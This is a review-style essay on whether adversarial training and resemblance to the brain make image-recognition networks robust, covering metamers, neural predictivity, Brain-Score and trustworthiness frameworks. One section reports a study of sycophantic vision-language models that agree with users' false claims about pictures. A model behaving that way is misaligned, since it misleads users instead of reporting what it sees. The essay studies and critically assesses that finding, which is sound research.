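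To find out what adversarial training changes, the researchers tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robustly trained versions. People also tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. So each standard network seems to be insensitive to differences that affect recognition by people and other networks, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation. Late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural.

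The test is better at ruling models out than at confirming them, because a system that only copied its input would pass perfectly without being able to recognise anything.

### Predicting responses in V1 and the auditory cortex

Brain recordings provide a more direct comparison. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, 2022) used standard and robustly trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to predict the responses of 166 neurons in macaque V1. The robustly trained versions did significantly better, and across 40 networks, those that were more accurate under attack tended to predict V1 better.

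Kong and colleagues also measured which spatial frequency each unit preferred, by showing the networks small striped patches. Many units preferred the finest stripes, but few V1 cells that serve the centre of gaze do. Adversarial training made the networks' preferences somewhat more like those of V1 cells. ResNet-50's similarity score rose from 0.76 to 0.82. ResNet-18's rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, which is less than the variation between repeated simulations, but it was trained against much smaller perturbations than ResNet-50.

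The most striking evidence comes from hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared a standard network that recognises spoken words with a robustly trained version. They fitted both to fMRI scans of people listening to natural sounds. The two networks predicted responses to new natural sounds about equally well, and their predictions were nearly identical, so the researchers could not use responses to such sounds to tell which network was the better model.

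The researchers therefore synthesised sounds for which the predictions would differ. For each voxel, a small block of tissue in the scan, they minimised

[ cov(s, r) ]² + ½ [ (var(s) − V)² + (var(r) − V)² ]

where s and r are the responses that the standard and robustly trained networks predict across the set of sounds. The first term pushes the covariance of the predictions towards zero. The others keep the predicted responses varied, so that scanner noise doesn't drown them out. V is five times the variance for natural sounds.

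Skrill and colleagues then scanned six new people. The robustly trained network predicted responses to the synthetic sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened in nearly every voxel of the auditory cortex. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by the same three researchers as evidence that adversarial training improves models of human hearing.

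This result clearly favours adversarial training, though the experiment compared only one pair of networks. It also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for poor control of monkey neurons, since a standard network's errors about features that hardly vary between natural sounds would show up only with synthetic sounds.

Adversarial training does not always make networks more like the brain. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (2024) reports that it made models of human fMRI responses more robust but worse at predicting brain activity.

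### How fast the variance of neural activity falls

Stringer and colleagues (2019) proposed a geometric reason why a robust system might resemble V1. They recorded from more than 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the mice viewed natural images. The responses to one image form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. The early components mainly reflect coarse image features, and the later ones reflect finer features.

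As *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* explains, the researchers used a version of the analysis that estimates only the variance related to the images, so random activity did not inflate the result. They found a power law:

variance of component n ∝ 1/n^α, with α close to 1

The exponent α determines how much of the variance reflects fine features. With 1,000 components, those after the first hundred account for 0.5% of the variance if α is 2, 31% if α is 1, and 70% if α is 0.5. Two images that differ only in tiny details can therefore produce very different responses if α is small. According to the theory, when α is below 1, a small change in the image could cause an unbounded change in the response. This result applies to an idealised population of neurons with infinitely many dimensions, but a slow fall in variance would still tend to make a real, finite population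 unstable.

A larger α would make the responses more stable but less detailed. *The fractal brain* describes the mouse code as a compromise between efficiency and robustness. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the same recordings with a different method and estimated that the responses occupy about 150 dimensions, which supports the view that V1 keeps a lot of detail.

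Kong and colleagues also found an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, although their sample of 166 neurons is too small to be sure. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the exponents, as the theory predicts, but they remained well below 1. Across all 40 networks, the exponent was only weakly correlated with accuracy under attack (0.36), and that correlation depended on the method used to choose the layer that best matched V1.

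These comparisons can't show that the exponent itself affects robustness. Nassar and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever a network's exponent differed from 1. Kong and colleagues report that the penalty improved adversarial robustness in networks trained on handwritten digits, and call for similar tests on large collections of photographs.

The power law is a plausible part of the explanation, but an exponent of 1 can't be necessary for the robustness that engineers measure, because robustly trained networks resist many attacks even though their exponents are far below 1. The theory concerns how much the whole pattern of activity changes, whereas a classifier gives the wrong answer only if the activity changes in a direction that affects the label.

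### Clear cases and borderline cases

If adversarial training makes a network more like the brain, the network and the brain should agree more about individual images. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tested this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They used recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys, with about 100 neurons from each monkey, and 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds, in eight categories such as cars, faces and fruit.

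For each pair of categories, say cars and faces, they found the direction in the space of neural activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. A value far towards the car side means a clear case of a car, and a value near the middle means a borderline case. They did the same with activity in the last layer before a network's output. (Before looking for the direction, they used principal component analysis to reduce the activity to 25 numbers, because neurons and networks differ so much in their number of dimensions.)

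Decision variable correlation (DVC) is the correlation between two observers' decision variables for images of the same category, averaged over the categories and pairs. Suppose a monkey's decision variables for three images of cars are 3, 2 and 1, and a network's are 1, 2 and 3, where a positive value means "car". Both classify every car correctly, but the correlation is −1 because the car that is clearest to the monkey is the most doubtful for the network.

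Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation even between identical brains. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated decision variables from each half separately:

corrected DVC = (correlation between observers) / (correlation between halves of the same observer)

They average several correlations for both the numerator and the denominator. If the correlation is 0.4 between observers and 0.8 between halves, the corrected DVC is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

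| Comparison | Average DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robustly trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robustly trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not make the networks any more like the monkeys. It made networks with different architectures much more like one another, so they seem to have converged on a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. Larger training datasets didn't help either, as the 13 networks trained on them averaged 0.24.

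Qian and colleagues argue that DVC is a fairer measure than error consistency, the κ used in many comparisons with people. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, then κ can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). For a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45, however similar the observers' decision variables are. Some of the low agreement reported between people and networks may therefore reflect unequal accuracy. DVC avoids this problem, but it assumes that the best linear classifier is a reasonable guide to how the brain uses V4 and IT. The data also come from only two monkeys, and the researchers warn against extending the results to people without further evidence.

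### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues directly compared robustly trained networks with people using controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models give different answers. A person's answer can then show which model is closer to human vision.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had tried this in 2020 with small images, including handwritten digits. When a standard network and a robustly trained one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robustly trained one, which is a point in favour of adversarial training. When two robustly trained networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image, so such images reveal little about how people categorise real objects.

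To get more meaningful images, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. They picked two robustly trained networks and two categories, A and B, then searched for an input to BigGAN that would produce an image x with a low value of

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give. If each network gives its assigned category a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.21. If the second network gives B only 0.1, the total is 2.41. An evolutionary algorithm ran the search by trying 22 inputs at a time and moving towards the better ones. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere.

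The researchers used two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all with strong results under AutoAttack. Four networks form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign a different category to each network in a pair from the eight categories, which included lion, tailed frog and garbage truck. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

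Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgments. Participants saw the two category names, chose one, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and didn't know that the names came from two networks that had classified the image differently. The table shows how often various predictions matched a participant's choice.

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with individual participants (%) |
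|---|---|
| A network, on images designed to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3 |
| The majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8 |
| The same four networks, on images designed using the other three | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robustly trained networks, on all images (average) | 67.3 |
| Another individual participant, on all images | 81.3 |

The targeted networks matched people's choices no more often than chance. Ambiguous images can't explain this, because even when all ten people chose the same category, each network agreed with them only 45 to 55% of the time. The result was similar for choices that participants said they were certain about, although other people's majority vote predicted those choices about 93% of the time. When the researchers accounted for how strongly people and networks preferred one category, they found a weak positive relationship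 for the two convolutional networks and no significant one for the transformers.

### What selection does to the numbers

An obvious worry is that the researchers chose the images because networks disagreed about them. Could any network have scored above 50%?

Reznik and colleagues answered this with a simulation. For each network, they generated artificial participants whose choices followed its probabilities, with enough randomness to match the disagreement between real people. Each network agreed with its artificial participants on 85.5 to 87.9% of the judgments of images designed to target it. A network that shared people's category preferences would therefore have scored about as well as the human majority, even on images selected for disagreement.

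However, the way the images were selected fixes the average score. The two networks targeted by each image give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them. The four networks' scores must therefore average 50%, however human-like the networks are as a group. The informative result is that no network stood out. For every pair of networks, the search found images that people classified fairly consistently. Whenever people agreed on a category, one of the two networks was wrong by human standards, and the networks made these errors about equally often.

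The 17 further networks are a better measure of the mismatch, because the researchers didn't use them to create or select images. These networks agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another, and the best reached only 73.2%. The gap is probably still larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, since the 17 networks were trained for the same threat model as the four targeted ones and may share some of their mistakes.

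People might also have peculiarities of their own. Nobody can run the same search on an individual's brain, so images designed for one person might make that person disagree with everyone else. Feather and colleagues consider a similar objection to their metamer test. They reply that changes to training and design greatly reduce networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree. The comparison with the 17 networks also avoids most of the difficulty, because the search targeted neither those networks nor the participants.

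Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy on clean images or under attack did not agree significantly better with people. Similarly, more robust networks didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. But Reznik and colleagues didn't test any standard networks, so their experiment can't show that adversarial training fails to improve agreement with people. It shows that even the strongest robustly trained networks are still far from matching people.

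### What a small neighbourhood leaves open

Reznik and colleagues reconcile these results by pointing out that adversarial training specifies little. An l∞ budget of 4/255 covers only changes that are tiny compared with the differences between photographs. The training therefore protects a small neighbourhood around each photograph but does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie in the space between. Many controversial images lie there, and people still classify them consistently.

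This explanation is incomplete, because some benefits of adversarial training appear far outside those neighbourhoods. Metamers start as random noise, and the synthetic sounds that favoured the robustly trained network were unlike natural ones. To keep its labels stable around a million photographs, a network probably has to learn to rely less on faint patterns in general, which changes how it responds to other images too. But two networks that both ignore faint patterns could still give different weight to a frog's colour and its outline, so learning to ignore those patterns doesn't teach a network to categorise things as people do.

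On this account, a robustly trained network should have its clearest advantage on inputs synthesised to exploit a standard network's excess sensitivity. It might have little or no advantage on ordinary inputs, as with the natural sounds and the images shown to the monkeys. Kong and colleagues' V1 results are a partial exception, perhaps because V1 represents local detail and standard networks have too many units that respond to very fine detail.

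Nobody has yet tested the explanation by varying only the neighbourhood. All of Reznik and colleagues' networks were developed for l∞ attacks at 4/255. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments on people, l2 training worked better than l∞ training, so it might also produce better agreement on controversial images.

Training networks to model what images of each category look like, as well as which label they should have, may be a better remedy than a larger neighbourhood. Reznik and colleagues suggest this approach, which would give the network guidance about images far from any training photograph. In the 2020 experiments with small images, classifiers of this kind predicted people's judgments better than ordinary ones. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024) also found a human-like shape bias and human-like errors in classifiers built from text-to-image generators. No one yet knows whether these classifiers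 would agree with people about controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

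## Whether brain-similarity scores predict robustness

Adversarial training makes networks more brain-like on some measures but not on others. Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks vision models, averages many such measures into one score. If networks with higher scores were reliably more robust, an engineer could use the score to choose a network without deciding in advance which attacks to test.

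### How the score works

In Brain-Score's benchmarks based on monkey recordings, a regression on the units in one layer of a model predicts each recording site's responses to new images. Each site's score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise. Brain-Score takes the median score across sites, then averages it with the results of other benchmarks.

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a version of the platform in which the overall score was the average of four numbers. Two measured how well the network predicted activity in V4 and IT, one compared its answers with people's, and one concerned how soon IT activity reveals an object's category. By 2025, the platform had more than a hundred benchmarks.

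The noise correction affects the result more than one might expect. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, use

score = r_pred² / r_cons²

where r_pred is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and r_cons measures how consistently a site responds to the same image. To find r_cons, they divide the repeated showings of each image into two halves and correlate the site's responses in one half with those in the other. If this correlation is h, then r_cons = 2h/(1 + h), which allows for each half containing only half the data. With h = 0.6, r_cons is 0.75. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the recordings then scores 0.36/0.5625 = 0.64.

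*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes a different correction, which divides the correlation by the geometric mean of the two systems' reliabilities before squaring it. If the site's reliability is 0.75 and the network always responds identically, the score for the same data is 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers corrected them in the same way.

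### What the regression ignores

The regression gives weight to the units that help predict brain responses, and the score doesn't penalise a network for its other units. Suppose a researcher records from two neurons, and a network has ten units. Two of the units respond exactly as the neurons do, and the other eight respond to faint textures that affect neither neuron. The regression gives the first two units all the weight, so the network gets a perfect score, just as it would without the other eight.

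The two networks could still differ greatly in robustness. If the larger one bases its labels mostly on the eight texture units, an attacker can change those labels by altering faint textures, without affecting the units that produced its brain-similarity score.

This may be one reason why very different networks get similar scores. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared a range of trained architectures on Brain-Score and found that their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.021 for V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for IT. V1 was the exception. Three VOneNets scored highest there, as expected, because they have a model of V1 built in. Prince and colleagues describe scores as increasingly saturated, so they compared networks by how well each could control neurons.

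### More than a hundred models under attack

The largest direct test of whether the score predicts robustness is *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025). Hoak and colleagues took 118 models from the Brain-Score library, with results on 106 benchmarks, and attacked them with AutoAttack at l∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They chose budgets much smaller than the usual 4/255 because larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to zero, leaving no differences among them to explain.

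The benchmarks fall into three classes. Neural benchmarks compare a network with brain recordings, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones mostly measure accuracy on ordinary or distorted images. Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack, behavioural scores 7% and engineering scores 27%.

A later version of the study, with 144 models and 105 benchmarks, found weaker relationships. The table shows the percentage of variance in accuracy under attack that each average score explained.

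| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

None of the relationships at 1/255 was statistically significant. Engineering scores may have done best at the smallest budget because accuracy under a very weak attack partly measures ordinary accuracy. A network can't correctly label an attacked image if it already gets the original wrong.

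Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. In the first version, two of the strongest used the responses of V1 and V2 neurons to images of textures. The V1 result fits Dapello and colleagues' 2020 finding that networks resembling V1 were more accurate under tiny attacks. Other strong benchmarks used cue-conflict images, and networks that classified these images by shape tended to be more robust. In the later version, behavioural benchmarks were often negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger attack budgets, and the neural benchmarks with the most negative correlations were typically based on fMRI.

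Even the benchmarks that best predict robustness may predict it only weakly. The chart of correlations in the later version has a colour scale from −0.4 to 0.4. If that covers the full range, no single benchmark explains more than about 16% of the variance in robustness. With over a hundred benchmarks and three budgets, some correlations would also stand out by chance.

### Could a few robust models explain the correlation?

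The models included some adversarially trained networks, such as versions of ResNet-50 trained with budgets of 1 and 3. Adversarial training makes networks more robust and strengthens their shape bias, so a few of these networks could create a correlation that doesn't hold for the other models.

Suppose that shape bias and robustness are uncorrelated among 95 standard networks, and that five robustly trained networks average three standard deviations higher on both but vary just as much around their averages. The correlation across all 100 networks is then about 0.30, so shape bias explains 9% of the variance in robustness. Removing the five robustly trained networks reduces the correlation to zero.

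Hoak and colleagues don't report the correlations without the adversarially trained models, so it is unclear how much of the trend depends on them. When they plotted the models by their benchmark results, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were widely scattered. They interpret this as evidence that robustness depends on specific kinds of similarity to the brain. But robustly trained networks would also cluster if their training made them resemble one another, which Qian and colleagues found when they compared networks with monkeys using decision variable correlation.

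The study also excluded all seven VOneNets, the models most relevant to the engineering claim, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Hoak and colleagues attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier results may have overestimated these networks' robustness. That suspicion is reasonable, but the failed runs don't measure how robust the networks are, and VOneNet kept more than half of its improvement against tiny attacks when its designers switched off the noise. Excluding these networks might have weakened the correlation between V1 scores and robustness, or removed a misleading contribution to it.

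### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers can find the units that the usual score ignores by running the regression the other way. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used the responses of macaque IT neurons to predict each unit in a network. The usual forward score measures how much of the neurons' activity the network can explain, and the reverse score measures how much of the network's activity the neurons can explain. In the example with ten units, the forward score is 100%, but the average reverse score is 20% because the two neurons predict only two of the units.

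According to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, on natural backgrounds. They also used 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

Networks with high forward scores explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but often contained units that those responses could not predict. Muzellec and Kar call these units "unique" and the units that IT predicts well "common". The common units also predicted behaviour better. In a related conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar report that the units that best matched IT were better than the worst-matching units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart.

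Electrodes sample very few of the neurons in IT, so a unit might seem unique only because the researchers didn't record from the neurons that carry the same information. Muzellec and Kar checked this by predicting one monkey's neurons from another's. The predictions worked about equally well in both directions, so small samples alone don't produce the asymmetry. The check can't fully rule out this explanation, because electrodes in two monkeys may pick up the same common kinds of neuron and miss the same rare ones, while researchers can record every unit in a network.

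Muzellec and Kar list adversarial robustness among the factors that influence reverse predictivity, along with the number of features and the training objective. Adversarial training should presumably raise the reverse score, because it reduces a network's reliance on faint patterns that IT may ignore. But a network with a higher reverse score might not agree more with monkeys about individual images, since Qian and colleagues found no such improvement in robustly trained networks.

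Unique units are also a plausible route for attacks, because an attacker could change them without affecting what the network shares with IT. To test this, researchers could attack a network, measure whether its unique units change more than its common ones, and see whether suppressing the unique units makes the network more robust. They could divide the units as *Bidirectional representational alignment* does, treating the 20% with the highest reverse scores as common and the 20% with the lowest as unique.

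Comparisons between animals can also provide a stricter standard for brain-similarity scores. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes first measuring what kind of mapping relates one animal's responses to another's, then using the same kind of mapping between model and brain in both directions. A good model's responses should resemble a typical animal's under this mapping. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) similarly proposes that a model's activity should differ from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from each other. A network with many units that can't be predicted from brain activity would fail these tests even if it predicted brain activity well.

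### Do the scores hold up on new images?

Researchers usually fit and test the regression on images from the same collection. A network's high score could therefore hold only for that kind of image, much as a classifier can do well on its usual test images and fail on sketches.

Madan and colleagues tested this with 8,233 photographs and recordings from seven monkeys, mostly in IT. They fitted the regression to the three quarters of the photographs with the lowest contrast, then tested it on the quarter with the highest. They did the same for hue, saturation, brightness and colour temperature, using eight networks.

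Predictions were much worse than in an ordinary test on a random quarter of the photographs. The best result was CLIP's on images with a high colour temperature, at 66% of its usual score, and the worst was a vision transformer's on highly saturated images, at 20%. These were ordinary photographs that people would easily recognise. Part of the drop could be statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when the test images cover a narrower range, but that seems unlikely to explain a loss of up to 80%.

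Scores fell further for test images less similar to those used for fitting. Madan and colleagues used a pretrained network to measure the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in the fitting set. They say this distance explains the drop well, but its rank correlation with the score was only about −0.45, so most of the variation had other causes.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, made a bigger change to the images. They fitted 38 networks to V4 recordings from three macaques viewing greyscale pictures of objects, then predicted the responses to synthetic abstract patterns. With a ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites for objects. For patterns, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

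Regressions fitted to the patterns instead predicted responses to patterns better, but hardly worked for objects. The network evidently had features that could predict V4's responses to either kind of image, but neither regression weighted them in a way that worked for both. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that a regression can give badly wrong weights to features that hardly vary in the images used for fitting. Some of the failure may therefore come from the regression rather than the network, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

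Models with similar scores can also make different predictions. For each site, Ren and Bashivan picked five models whose scores differed by no more than 2%. Some pairs of models made nearly the same predictions for individual images, while others disagreed widely.

### Robustness and generalisation in the same networks

Ren and Bashivan also tested whether networks that are better at recognising unusual images predict brain responses better. They measured the accuracy of 33 networks on ImageNet and on four harder collections: sketches, artistic renditions, corrupted photographs, and natural photographs chosen because classifiers that rely on simple cues misclassify them. Accuracy on these collections was not significantly correlated with the networks' brain-similarity scores, which measured how well they predicted V4 responses to objects and to patterns.

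The results for adversarial robustness were more favourable. Networks that were more accurate under PGD attacks predicted V4's responses to objects significantly better, mainly when the attacks were small. Accuracy under attack did not correlate significantly with how well networks predicted responses to synthetic patterns, but the five that predicted those responses best had all undergone adversarial training.

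These findings are compatible because the benefit did not keep growing with robustness. Among adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, those trained with intermediate budgets predicted V4 best, and smaller or larger budgets led to worse predictions. A relationship that rises and then falls can leave the overall correlation close to zero. It also makes the score less useful for choosing a network, because the network that best predicts V4 may not be the one that best withstands a strong attack.

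### Better classifiers, worse models of IT?

Early work found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted neural responses better, which suggested that progress in engineering would automatically produce better models of the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) claims that among recent networks, the more accurate ones predict responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well. The researchers showed two monkeys each image at many positions to map how strongly the neurons responded to each part of it. They then fitted networks to these maps using Brain-Score's regression method. This test is more demanding because a network must match the neurons' responses to particular parts of an image, not just to the whole.

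Later evidence supports part of this claim. Ren and Bashivan found no significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and predictions of V4, so the early trend seems to have stopped, though they didn't find a reversal. Their results don't contradict a decline in IT, because they studied V4 and didn't map responses to parts of images. Qian and colleagues found that networks trained on larger datasets agreed slightly less with monkeys than standard networks did, which is closer to the 2023 claim.

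Brain-similarity scores conflict most clearly with engineering goals over the choice of training data. Ren and Bashivan compared networks of the same architecture trained on ImageNet, on 400 million captioned images and on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The ImageNet versions predicted V4 responses significantly better for both objects and patterns. But most of the networks that generalise best to distorted images were trained on very large collections. An engineer who chose between these networks by their V4 score might therefore pick the one that generalises worse.

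### Do brain-like image encoders resist misleading prompts?

Vision-language models also tend to go along with the user, even when the user disputes a correct description of a picture. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* that models resist such pressure better if their image encoders resemble early visual cortex.

They tested 12 openly available models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. To measure similarity to the brain, they used each model's image encoder to predict fMRI responses from eight people. To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 6,400 false claims about pictures, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there, and asked whether it agreed. If it disagreed, they repeated the claim with more pressure.

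Models that better predicted early visual cortex (V1 to V4) tended to be less sycophantic, meaning they agreed with fewer false claims. The correlation was −0.44, which explains about 19% of the variance. Randomly resampling the models (a bootstrap) gave a 95% interval from −0.74 to −0.03, but a permutation test, which shuffles the sycophancy rates between models, gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Similarity averaged over all the visual areas was not significantly related to sycophancy.

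Shah and colleagues also tested 30 correlations between six sets of brain areas and five kinds of false claim. Only the correlation between early visual cortex and claims that a visible object was absent had a p-value below 0.05 (−0.60, p = 0.040). One or two such results would be expected by chance, and this one was not significant after their correction for multiple comparisons. They also stress that the main correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, but this is weaker support than it sounds because any two of these subsets share ten of their eleven models. Leaving out the most sycophantic model weakened the correlation to −0.33.

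Brain-similarity scores were only loosely related to robustness across individual models. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest score for early visual cortex but ended up agreeing with 73% of the false claims. Two versions of SmolVLM had fairly similar scores, 0.350 and 0.329, but one ended up agreeing with 4% of the claims and the other with 99%.

The test also can't distinguish yielding to pressure from a habit of saying "agree". Every claim was false, so a model that always disagreed would look perfectly resistant and one that always agreed would look completely sycophantic, even if neither used the picture. Three of the models accepted exactly 80.7% of the claims at the first attempt, which may reflect a habit of agreeing. Adding true claims to the test would have exposed such a habit.

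Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. The misleading information was also in the text, so the result does not directly bear on adversarial changes to images. They propose training image encoders to match early visual cortex and then repeating the prompts. Like the experiments that train networks on brain recordings, that experiment would need a shuffled control, because any further training might change how often a model agrees.

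## What a claim of trustworthiness would require

A system is trustworthy for a given use if people have good reason to rely on it for that use, so a claim of trustworthiness has to specify the use. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that “sees” like we do* (2025) describes a project in Lisbon to test whether EVNets, which begin with models of the retina, thalamus and V1, can analyse medical scans from different manufacturers' machines. A network could deserve trust for that job and still be a bad choice for detecting forged documents, where forgers are trying to fool it.

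### Where NIST puts robustness

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, fairness and privacy protection. It describes validation as showing, with evidence, that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application".

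NIST puts generalisation and adversarial robustness under different headings. It treats "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, and lists it under "valid and reliable". It lists adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", along with data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and the theft of models. The headings overlap somewhat, because resilience also covers unexpected use. But a reader who learns that a network is "robust" in NIST's sense still knows little about how it would perform under attack.

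Treating generalisation and adversarial robustness separately is sensible because evidence for one can't replace evidence for the other. When Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models, the networks with the most adversarial training did worst on randomly distorted images. Resisting perturbations is also only part of security, since a network that withstands every perturbation could still have learned from poisoned data.

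ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" to the framework in February 2026, and that nine trade associations had asked it to keep the core structure.

### The argument from the brain

The case for trusting a network because it resembles the brain has four premises:

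1. Biological vision is robust.
2. The network shares the mechanism that makes biological vision robust.
3. Sharing that mechanism makes the network robust.
4. Robustness in tests carries over to the intended use.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together a 0.8⁴ chance, or about 41%.

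If the argument from the brain fails, a brain-inspired network could still be trustworthy. A hospital could test one on its own scans and find that it works well, but the tests would then justify relying on it, and the resemblance to the brain would add little. The argument matters most for cases the tests don't cover, such as an attack or a kind of image that nobody thought to try.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, give the most detailed case for brain-inspired models. Photographs contain many features that predict the right label, but most of them become unreliable when the image changes slightly. A network trained only for accuracy will probably use many of these unreliable features. Evolution has selected brains that cope with changing conditions, so copying how brains represent the world might give a network more dependable features. Mineault and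 colleagues also point out that people are biased, easily manipulated and sometimes violent, so they suggest imitating only particular strengths, such as robust perception.

### How robust is human vision?

People resist the attacks that defeat standard networks, but their robustness is hard to measure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough estimate. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images when attacked with AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network, and on average got about 64% right. Their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% if they also classified the other 7,371 correctly.

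Three researchers are a tiny and unusual sample. They did 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same images, which implies that they got more than a tenth of those wrong, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, and one designed for the three people might have lowered their scores further.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. An image counted as valid if two of four observers, one of them GPT-4, named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Some of the errors that the usual benchmark counts against networks therefore result from faults in the benchmark.

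The first premise is safe if it means that changes nobody can see rarely alter what people report seeing. It is less safe for perturbation budgets like 8/255 on very small photographs. It also doesn't imply that every stage of the visual system is robust. Recording sites in monkey IT react strongly to small perturbations, so whatever keeps perception stable may act in a later area than the ones engineers usually copy.

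### Does the network share the right mechanism?

Nobody knows which mechanism makes biological vision robust, so we can't yet confirm that a network shares it. Mineault and colleagues accept that there is no theory of why training on brain data makes networks more robust. They also cite Olshausen and Field's well-known estimate that neuroscientists don't understand what 85% of V1 does, even though V1 is one of the best-studied brain areas.

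One proposal is to build a sensory digital twin, a large network trained to predict how neurons respond to any image. A shared core turns the image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron weights those features to predict that neuron's response. Researchers could then examine the twin's internal workings to learn how it produces robust features, which is much easier than doing the same in a brain.

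Mineault and colleagues estimate from ten earlier studies that explaining 80% of the explainable variance in neurons' responses would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. The core, which is the part worth copying, improves much more slowly with extra data than the readouts do, and a poor core limits the accuracy of every readout, however long the recording.

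These recording times are practical, but an 80% score might not be enough. As Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, most of the studies tested their models on images similar to those used for fitting. A twin could predict responses to photographs very well and still be wrong about adversarial images because, as Wang and colleagues explained, ordinary photographs barely reveal errors about features that hardly vary from one photograph to the next. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend recording responses to adversarial images and training the twins on those too.

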